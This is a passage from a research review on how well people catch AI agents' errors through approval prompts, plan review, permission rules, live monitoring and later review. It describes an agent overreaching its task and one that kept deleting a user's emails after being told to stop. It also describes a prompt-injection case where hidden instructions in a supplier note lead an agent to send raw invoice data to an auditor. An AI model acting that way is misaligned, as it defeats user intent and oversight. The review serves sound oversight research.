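Some of their proposals would at least make a decline visible. An organisation could record how long people spend on each request and check whether that time falls while the approval rate stays the same. This would take little effort, but the result would be ambiguous because people also get faster with practice. The researchers also suggest planting known errors, which is the only one of these proposals that would measure the catch rate directly. After a miss, they suggest giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training.

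### Better evidence at the gate

Reviewers can't detect some errors from the approval request alone. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

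The researchers tested whether better information helps with such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest version gave a short description of the action. Another added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller version also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

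The researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around what would happen if the person approved the request. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approving would send the attachment to the auditor, with links to the events that supported this. The person then had to decide whether that result was acceptable.

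| Approval screen | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 68 of 120 (56.7%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 81 of 120 (67.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence ledger | 91 of 120 (75.8%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

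The catch rate rose by more than 30 percentage points from the simplest screen to the ledger, while the false-alarm rate rose by about 6. When all the decisions on each screen are pooled, d' rises from about 1.3 to 1.8, so people became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. The criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, so they also became more inclined to judge a request unsafe. The added information apparently caused both changes.

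Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The advantage of the ledger over the log is much less certain. After adjusting for differences in the tasks and among the participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They estimate that it also reduced approvals of legitimate requests by 1.7 points, with a range from a 10.9-point reduction to a 7.5-point increase. The comparison is exploratory because only 20 people used each screen and the researchers did not register an analysis plan in advance.

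When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people did no better with the ledger than with the log, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. The researchers suspect that a single sentence cannot convey a chain that passes through several files. For the printer's payment, one sentence might be enough, such as "This account number comes from an email received today and replaces the one you have used before." A fraud spread over several emails and files would be harder to summarise.

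The request appeared at the same moment on all four screens, just before the action, so a gate's catch rate could range from 45 to 76 percent without any change in timing. If another study compared a gate that showed only a short description with a later review that showed the full record, a 30-point difference might come entirely from how much information reviewers saw.

Even with the simplest screen, volunteers caught a much larger share than the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers caught with permission prompts. This may be because the volunteers only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write software. Each volunteer also judged just 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that people who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

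The additional false alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that people refuse safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the study. They would catch about 15 of the 20 with the ledger and 9 with the simplest screen, but with the ledger they would also refuse about 57 more legitimate requests. Ignoring the extra reading time, the ledger would be worth using only if allowing an unsafe action did more than about nine times as much harm as stopping a legitimate one. That is probably true of a payment to a forger, but not of putting a message in the wrong folder.

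The ledger also depends on software that can find the consequence. In the study with volunteers, the ledger's statements were always correct. Hossain and colleagues tested the software separately on 240 scripted requests, half of them unsafe. It flagged 107 of the 120 unsafe requests, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the 120 legitimate requests, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. If the software misses a violation, the reviewer's screen won't show it, and a confident but mistaken statement could persuade someone to approve an action they would otherwise have questioned. The researchers say a future study should show people wrong summaries and measure how many they catch.

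The researchers also suggest letting the software block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, noting what evidence is missing. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe, a person would see about 17 of the 1,000 at the rates in their test. Only about one of those 17 would be a real violation. The software would also wrongly block about 41 legitimate requests, and someone would have to correct those mistakes. But the person would make 17 decisions instead of 1,000, with a stated reason to look closely at each. The researchers have not yet tested this arrangement with people.

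## Does approving a plan or setting rules in advance catch more?

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. Someone approving by reflex could hardly turn down two plans in five, but neither figure is a catch rate. If p is the share of plans that are really faulty, then

- share of plans rejected = p × H + (1 − p) × F

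and very different reviewers can arrive at the same total. Suppose that 40 percent of plans are faulty, and that users reject 90 percent of the faulty ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. They reject 39 percent overall. Users who can't tell a good plan from a bad one, and turn down 39 percent of each, get the same figure.

Plans probably contain more faults than single commands, since a plan commits the program to many decisions before it has opened most of the files involved. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, as when reading the steps for a new web page makes someone realise that they want a different page. To measure how many bad plans people catch, researchers have to know beforehand which plans are bad.

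### Plans that look right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. Three of the tasks started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

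The study had four groups of about 60 participants. One group could edit the plan before the assistant began, one could approve, correct or replace each action as it came up, one could do both, and one could do neither.

| What people could do | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54% |
| Review each action | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These averages are close together, but they combine effects that ran in opposite directions. In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, but the plan put both exchanges into one step, so the unedited plan failed every time. Although a tutorial had explained this limit to the participants, only 10 percent of those who could edit the plan and 13 percent of those who could also review the actions got the right result.

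In the alarm task, the original plan was correct. The assistant succeeded 95 percent of the time when people left both the plan and the actions alone, and 75 percent when they could edit the plan. Editing a correct plan is a harmful kind of false alarm because it can introduce an error.

He and colleagues also asked every participant whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit, everyone saw the same plans, so a "no" counts as an objection. On average, about 13 percent of the people in these groups distrusted the flawed plans, and about 13 percent distrusted the correct ones. These group averages give a d' of about zero.

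That result needs qualifying, because a flawed plan did not always lead to failure. The flawed plan for a credit-card payment still gave the right result in more than 70 percent of cases, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test, and only about 16 percent distrusted it. The researchers suspect that the plans were too plausible, since they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Being able to edit the plans did not help people match their trust to the plans' quality on any task, and on the alarm task it made the match worse. It also made people less confident and the work more demanding.

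Someone who judged every plan perfectly would still have missed many errors. In 235 of the 717 cases where the assistant had a top-quality plan, the result was still wrong. Nearly all of these failures occurred because the assistant got a detail of an action wrong, such as a date or an amount, or failed to produce a valid action. In the trip-planning task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. Letting people review each action raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 percent. The timing of the review seems to explain part of the difference here, since the wrong itinerary did not exist when people read the plan. But people reviewing actions could also replace them, and about three quarters of these reviewers still ended up with the wrong trip.

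The assistant in this experiment is old, and newer models write better plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a test of three models on the same 200 problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read, while GPT-5-mini produced 5 faulty plans and no unreadable ones. At GPT-5-mini's rate, a reviewer would see one faulty plan in 40, which is rare enough for the prevalence effect to matter if it applies to plans. The faults in the GPT-3.5 Turbo plans were often spread over the whole plan, and correcting a single step rarely repaired them, at least when another language model played the user.

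People may do better if the software asks them something specific about the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions before they could judge the draft. Others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting faulty AI output) more than the other versions did, without making the task feel more demanding. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

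In the mailbox case, a question about assumptions might draw the owner's attention to the step of updating supplier details, which is based on the assumption that the messages come from the suppliers. Everyone who got the questions saw them at the same point in the task, so Ghosh and colleagues provide evidence for changing what people do during a plan review, but not for moving the review earlier or later.

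### A day under three sets of permissions

With standing rules, the user decides even earlier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compared such rules with two other arrangements. The 113 participants, who did not work in the software industry, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting out an inbox to getting to the airport and wrapping up the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's request. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and announcing the trip in public.

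The first group, 34 people, allowed or denied every action. The second group, 44 people, decided only on the 10 actions that a language model had already escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The model had let the other 8 go ahead. The third group, 35 people, set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

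People who judged every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions. The figure was 53.9 percent with model review and 39.6 percent (97 of 245) with standing rules. After adjustment, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than approval of every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The gap of about 15 points between the rules and model review is no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrects for the number of comparisons. The assistant completed 94.1 percent of the required actions when people judged every action and 96.9 percent with model review. Completion was also high with standing rules.

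Participants who set rules in advance caught fewer errors, but they left most decisions for later. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which made the assistant request approval when the action came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The poor result is therefore better evidence of how these people answered requests than of how well rules work when they settle a question beforehand.

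In Yan's counts, the 26 rules that settled something without asking the user covered 46 overreach actions and blocked 31, or 67 percent. When a rule sent overreach to the user, the user blocked 66 of 199, or 33 percent. But the firm rules also covered 28 required actions and blocked 11 of those, a false-alarm rate of 39 percent. The numbers are small, and people who write "never" may be more cautious than others to begin with. Still, one firm rule for all spending has to treat the airport ride the user asked for the same way as the lounge pass nobody asked for.

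The breadth of the categories does not explain every choice of "ask", however. Both of the actions that touched private information were overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked any legitimate action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never" there and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 54 percent of the overreach instead of 40 percent. Yan points out that participants were writing a general rule without knowing which cases it would cover, so keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

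### Why did people approve so much?

When the assistant asked for approval, people with standing rules approved each of the seven overreach actions more often than the other groups did. For example, 61 percent of them approved buying the lounge pass, compared with 32 percent of those who judged every action. The comparison is biased because it leaves out people whose rules had already blocked or allowed the purchase. Yan can't say why approval was higher. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but nobody has tested this.

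Some approvals contradicted what the same people had said earlier. Before the day began, every participant answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask" rule faced an overreach action after saying the assistant should never do such a thing, and in 24 of them they approved it. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, such as the small sum involved. They may also have found it easier to say yes to a particular request than to a general question.

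Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action the task did not call for as overreach, even if the person would have liked it done. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 98 of the 109 people the assistant asked said yes. Many of them probably thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call, people who judged every action blocked about 68 percent of the overreach, and people with model review blocked about 60 percent. Reading private messages is a clearer violation, but more than a third of those who judged every action allowed it.

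Results from the first two arrangements can be converted into d', which measures participants' ability to tell errors from correct work, and c, which measures how readily they object. Yan does not make this calculation. It uses group averages, so the values don't describe any individual participant.

| | Overreach blocked (H) | Required actions blocked (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.66 |
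| Model review, whole system | 53.9% | 3.1% | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Model review, people's decisions only | 53.9% | about 11% | 1.3 | 0.55 |

The last two rows describe the same decisions. With model review, people refused about 15 of 484 required actions, or 3.1 percent. But the model had approved most of the required actions without asking, so each person judged only three: trashing a promotional email, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. All of these refusals came from the 132 times that people saw one of those three requests, so the reviewers' own false-alarm rate was about 11 percent. The rate for the whole system is lower because it also counts the easy cases, which the model approved.

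The drop in d' could reflect harder cases, so it doesn't show that model review made people worse at judging. The three required actions that reached them were two deletions and a purchase, which look more like overreach than looking up a travel time does. People who judged everything refused about 22 required actions. If all 22 refusals had fallen on those three actions, the false-alarm rate there would be 22 percent, and d' for the ten actions that the model escalated would be only about 1.0.

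Model review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 and raised the share that were overreach from 39 to 70 percent. People caught slightly less of the overreach, though with groups this size the difference could easily be chance. They should have caught more if rare errors and repeated prompts were the main reasons for misses. The experiment is a weak test of both explanations, since overreach was common in either arrangement and 18 requests are too few to tire most people. It does show that escalating the right actions isn't enough. The model sent every case of overreach to the user, and participants, who had been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, still approved 46 percent of them.

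Several features of the study limit what it can show about timing. It took about 11 minutes on average, and no one could lose real money or messages. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited only for the group with standing rules, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the 94 people who were, only 16 of whom had rules, the rules did even worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action. In that sample, the assistant also completed about 4 points more of the required actions with rules than when people judged every action. Since people with rules blocked less overreach and fewer required actions, the results suggest that they were more reluctant to object, and not necessarily worse at recognising overreach.

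The three arrangements also differed in more than timing. People with rules had to think about categories first, received different instructions and saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. The experiment compares complete designs, as Yan acknowledges, so it cannot show what would happen if the same people made the same decisions earlier. The rules also did not reliably save time. Those with rules spent an average of 129 seconds on their decisions, including the set-up, compared with 142 seconds for those who judged every request. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

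### Rules in everyday use

Programmers who use Claude Code tend towards the opposite extreme from Yan's participants. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

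These programmers had presumably answered many requests before they wrote a rule, and wanted fewer of them. Yan's participants wrote theirs before the assistant had asked for anything. In one case the rule covers almost nothing, and in the other it covers far more than the user is likely to have considered. Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on a person's repeated decisions. After several approved messages to the same colleague, for example, it could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. Such a rule would come from cases the user had seen, but it would also repeat any mistakes in those approvals. For example, if the owner had paid the forger three times, the software might offer to allow further payments to the forger without asking.

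A written rule can also fail. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. Her instruction was text for the model to follow, with no separate program to enforce it. Yan built a program that enforces rules, using a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Many of the tools in the test were deliberately ambiguous, so errors might be less common in ordinary use. In the experiment with people, Yan had fixed the categories by hand, so the 39.6 percent does not include such mistakes.

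People who use agents every day often seem to prefer limits set beforehand. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. A language model sorted the posts by what mattered to the writer and whether the agent had provided it, and the researchers then read a sample of 240 excerpts. Users described the agent doing useful work within limits they had set in advance, for instance by installing it on a rented server where it could not reach their files. They also seemed content to check results afterwards. They complained about requests in the middle of a task, especially for steps they had already authorised, and one user's agent ran on a machine where the approval window never appeared.

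The posts are evidence about the burden of supervision, but they don't count errors, and a user who is happy with a limit may not have noticed the errors that got past it. Ma and colleagues also counted posts rather than people, so a few frequent writers could have a large influence on the results. The language model assigned most of the labels, and these matched the human coders' labels well in some categories and less well in others.

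One user quoted in the study had reduced their involvement to a single rule, that the agent may not send anything until a person has approved it. Like most of the rules in Yan's experiment, this is an "ask" rule, but it applies only to sending and doesn't interrupt the rest of the agent's work. The study does not report how many bad messages that user has stopped.

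## How well do people catch errors by watching an AI system work?

In passive monitoring, the person is not prompted to make a decision. They have to notice an error among many correct actions, decide that it justifies interrupting, and step in while that still helps. The mailbox owner has one minute to do all this before the forged payment goes out. Experiments with AI agents are few and recent, so most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from older research on radar and cockpits.

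### Long watches for rare events

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long a radar operator could keep watch before missing too much. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

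As with the permission prompts, either a loss of sensitivity or a higher criterion could produce such a fall. Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that the cause depends on the task. Sensitivity tended to fall when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In slower tasks, or when the standard was in view, the decline came mostly from a higher criterion, as people came to expect that nothing would happen. Later reviews found losses of sensitivity in other tasks too, so this distinction is only a rough guide.

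Watching an agent's log is probably one of the harder tasks. Its lines appear quickly, and to recognise the forgery the owner has to compare a new account number with one they half remember. If the log showed the old number beside the new one, the owner wouldn't have to remember it. This would help less if the owner had watched 90 harmless steps and no longer expected a bad one.

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how operators detect failures, lists what improved detection in vigilance experiments: stimulants, loud noise, the threat of an electric shock, and signals that were longer, stronger, more complex or more frequent. Designers can make a signal last longer. For example, if a changed account number stayed highlighted until the owner dismissed it, a few seconds of inattention would matter less.

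### Watching compared with steering

Someone who only supervises a process may lose track of what it is doing and why, because they don't get the feedback they would get from running it by hand. They may then be slower to recognise a fault and less able to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In a series of experiments that Gawron describes, Kessel and Wickens had participants either steer with a joystick to follow a moving target or watch an automatic system steer. The researchers changed how the controlled system responded without warning, and participants pressed a trigger when they noticed. The people who were steering noticed sooner and more accurately. People did no worse with a stick that offered no resistance, although Kessel and Wickens had suspected that the feel of the stick helped them notice the change.

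Participants later did a second task at the same time. Mental arithmetic made those who were watching worse at detecting failures, while a second tracking task made those who were steering worse. Watching apparently competes with thinking, so people may catch fewer of an agent's errors if they write a report while it works in another window.

In a study that Parasuraman and three colleagues summarised in 1996, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while either looking after the engines themselves or monitoring an automated system that did so. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions by hand but less than 40 percent when monitoring the automated system, where pilots detected less than 60 percent. People in both roles could report a malfunction as soon as it occurred, so the gap between 70 and 40 percent comes from the difference in their tasks, not from when they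 could report problems. In another experiment, people noticed a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable, much as the prevalence effect would predict.

By contrast, pilots in an older flight-simulator study caught failures better when the autopilot was flying. In 1977, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no view outside. The pilots controlled everything by hand, only the sideways or only the up-and-down movement, or nothing, and the autopilot handled the rest. They missed failures only in a direction they were controlling themselves. They also took longer to notice failures when flying by hand.

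William Rouse tried to reconcile these results in 1981. He suggested that steering helps if it provides direct clues to a failure and leaves the person enough attention to use them. Following a target with a joystick may meet both conditions, while landing blind in gusty wind may not. Gawron finds this very plausible, but the review also reports that the pilots' measured workload rose as the automation took over more of the landing. That doesn't fit Rouse's explanation, which requires hand flying to have been more work. Ephrath and Curry themselves concluded that the form of control affected detection separately from workload.

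People might stay engaged in a task if they kept a small part of it. Kerstholt and Passenier tested this with 30 maritime students who had to diagnose disturbances in a simulated ship's systems. Some had to enter values from the affected systems before they got advice. Others received a finished diagnosis from a fully automatic system. The advice was the same, but the students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both aids, the students who had entered values also worked through the problems in a more orderly way.

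How well people catch errors also depends on the kind of error. In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues made an autopilot fail during simulated final approaches. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures when it steered slowly off course, and 39 of 216, or 18 percent, when it went dead. Without a warning light, they took about 16 seconds on average to notice a dead autopilot and 7 seconds to notice a drifting one. An agent can also fail by not doing something. If it skips one of the twelve invoices, no line in the log is wrong, and the owner has to notice that a line is missing.

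People catch some errors late. Beringer and Harris had 24 pilots deal with malfunctions in a simulator. The pilots reacted within five seconds when the aircraft suddenly rolled, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes when the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level began to drift. The owner's one minute is well within that range.

Gawron's review gives misses and delays but no false-alarm rates, so the people who steered and those who watched may have differed in how readily they reported a fault as well as in how well they recognised one.

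### Deciding to interrupt

People can notice a problem and still be unsure whether to act on it. The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's exercise knew from the start that one aircraft's radio was dead, but they ended up leaving the aircraft alone. The researchers had prepared them with mock pages from future handbooks and let them draw possible movements on a still picture of the radar display. One controller expected the aircraft to land at the nearest suitable airport, while another expected it to fly to a holding point and circle. One of them finally asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

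Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has to impose broad restrictions that are hard to justify to pilots who see no reason for them, while one who waits for better evidence has to take over when the situation is already getting worse. The researchers argue that training and experience can't remove the conflict, because gathering evidence uses up time the controller needs to solve the problem.

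The conflict should be milder when a pause does little harm. An agent can usually stop while someone thinks, unlike an aircraft in flight. If the owner halts the agent at 11:19 and phones the printer, the owner loses perhaps ten minutes. But an agent that is halfway through moving a database to a new server is more like the aircraft, because stopping it may leave both copies unusable.

Dekker and Woods also distinguish between an anomaly, which is a departure from normal in the process itself, and an exception, which is a watcher's judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling the anomaly well. The distinction suits AI agents because they often make mistakes and then correct them. A failed test in a programming agent's log is an anomaly, and the agent may fix it two steps later. Users who interrupt at every failed test will stop many runs that were going well, but if they always wait,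 they will sometimes let the agent build on its mistake.

The researchers think an automatic alarm would not solve this problem either, because designers would still have to choose the threshold that triggers it, and they typically set it too low or too high. They would prefer the machine to report continuously how much difficulty it is having with the task, so that the person can ask questions and get involved gradually.

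People who watch a system also get poor feedback on their decisions to interrupt it. If a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the danger was real. Dekker and Woods expect controllers to intervene later and later until a close call scares them into acting earlier again. False alarms are hard to count for the same reason, since a stopped run has no outcome to compare with the watcher's judgement.

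The double bind comes from a discussion, but Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) compared management by consent with management by exception in an experiment, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*. They had pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background operate a simulator for unmanned aircraft, and measured their mission performance, workload and situation awareness (how well a person understands what is going on). They found no significant difference between consent and exception or among the three groups, and no sign that either arrangement suited one group better.

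That result might surprise the airline pilots in the earlier survey, who strongly preferred consent. But it wasn't statistically significant, so there could still be a difference too small for the experiment to detect. Mission performance also doesn't show what share of errors operators catch, because an operator who stopped three errors and one who met none can complete the same flight equally well.

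### Experiments with AI agents

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate websites through the screen, as a person would. They compared four strategies that differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not equally improve people's success at stopping such an action once it was visible.

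A firm that counted only the errors left at the end might credit its watchers with catching problems that the agent never caused. The comparison of interventions isn't entirely even, though, because if planning removes the obvious errors, those that remain may be harder to spot. An unchanged success rate could then hide some improvement. The researchers' interviews suggest that people intervened when a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, and the line "supplier record updated" in the mailbox log doesn't seem to need it.

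*Dark patterns* are interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for an extra. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing an agent on such pages in a simple "watch mode". They could approve or veto the agent's actions as well as observe them, so the study didn't test passive monitoring alone. Their oversight helped avoid the dark patterns, but it took mental effort and could narrow their attention.

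The most detailed counts come from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent that wrote code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks participants had to run. In the remaining two it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The introduction told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and test the code after each change, so the experiment lies somewhere between watching an agent work and reviewing its actions afterward.

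Participants caught 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. A defect counted as caught only if the participant also repaired it.

| Silent defects | Caught and repaired |
|---|---|
| First three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Last three tasks | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Directly after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Between the two sets of tasks, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. Their improvement may come from that feedback or from practice. They reviewed the work at the same point in both sets. The difficulty of the defect mattered even more, since the catch rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent.

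The last two rows suggest that a visible failure makes people alert for one task, until a single success undoes the effect. But the 11 cases come from only six people, and the two rows add up to one catch fewer than the paper's overall figures imply. People who had not yet met a visible failure in the same set of tasks caught 39 percent, so the low rate after a correct task is the one that stands out. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but a larger experiment is needed to test it.

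Participants seldom knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings across tasks. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they caught it.

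People also spent longer on the tasks in which they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect rather than checking. They spent a larger share of their time on those tasks without typing, 62 percent compared with 43 percent, so a company that judged reviewers by how busy they looked could favor those who catch fewer defects.

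Programming skill seemed to matter more than practice with agents. Beginners caught 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did. Likewise, knowing how suppliers behave may help a reviewer notice a forged invoice more than having watched the agent for months.

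### How developers supervise agents

In ordinary work, many people don't watch for long enough for the vigilance decrement to occur. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about their work with programming agents in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely monitored a running agent, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the log. They became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns. They split their work into small tasks, so each run was short and they could check the result. The researchers think this is one reason the developers monitored so little.

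Interrupting was also less useful than it sounds. One developer said that an agent corrected mid-task "doesn't get back on track", so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A late interruption therefore meant losing most of the work done so far. These users could easily pause an agent but not correct it, so they faced part of the same dilemma as the controllers.

In surveys, people report overseeing agents more actively. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners how they oversee agents and allowed several answers. The most common answer, given by 69 percent, was that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Fifty-two percent said they check the result at the end, and 40 percent said they let the agent run with little monitoring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57 percent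 of 203 developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

The surveys and the interviews don't necessarily conflict. Someone who glances at the screen every few minutes and stopped an agent once last week can truthfully say on a survey that they interrupt agents. The interviews also took place about a year before the surveys, and both agents and habits changed in between. None of these studies checked what the developers missed, so they show how people supervise agents but not what share of errors they catch.

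Users' own accounts explain why a watcher's attention wanders. Among the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues, 42 percent sometimes skipped or cut short reading the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or the amount of text. Thirty-two percent watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning too closely turned them from a user who benefits from AI into someone who maintains it. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described starting an agent and turning to something else, in one case YouTube.

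When developers intervene, it is more often because the agent is doing the task wrong than because it is doing something dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54 percent because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 percent gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Risky commands may be rarer, or they may be harder to notice in time, because a destructive command can take up a single line while a wrong direction shows over many steps.

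As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions to watching it work. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, and also interrupted it more often. Some of those interruptions will be replacing refusals, because a user who has turned off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one. The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. To find that out, researchers would have to establish which of the interrupted runs were going wrong, and how many bad runs nobody interrupted.

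## How many errors do people find after the work is done?

People who start an agent and turn to something else usually judge its work after it has finished, when they find some of its errors but miss many. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who saw an agent's ordinary log recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who saw a chat record of tasks that had gone wrong recognised the failure in 7 of 23 cases. Both studies also tested a different display, but neither changed when the review took place.

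### What a later review gains and loses

At 5 p.m., the owner of the mailbox has more evidence to check than in the morning. The hotels have confirmed the bookings, so the owner can compare the dates with those in the confirmations. The log now covers every step from the forged email to the payment. The owner also has an hour to think before the bank releases the transfers, instead of one minute.

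Once the work is done, the owner can only undo a mistake, which may mean redoing later work that depended on it. The owner may also have lost track of what they wanted. Many of the people Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied wanted to do other things while the agent worked, and one said that without an immediate check, "it's hard for me to go back". Others changed their goals once they saw results, for example by adding dishes to an order after reading the menu. One participant asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. The participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six but called that "probably good enough", though an experimenter scoring the list against the original request would count a miss.

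A check after the work is done can sometimes still prevent harm. If an agent only answers a question, nothing happens until someone uses the answer, so checking it before then can prevent as much harm as an approval gate. But if the agent has posted a message, colleagues may have read it before anyone reviews it.

### Errors in the result and errors in the record

In an output check, a reviewer inspects what the agent produced, and in a process check, how the agent produced it. An output check would catch a hotel booked for the wrong night, because the confirmation gives the date. It may miss a forged payment, since a list of names and amounts would show the right supplier and sum. In a process check, the reviewer could see from the log that the account number came from an email that arrived the same morning.

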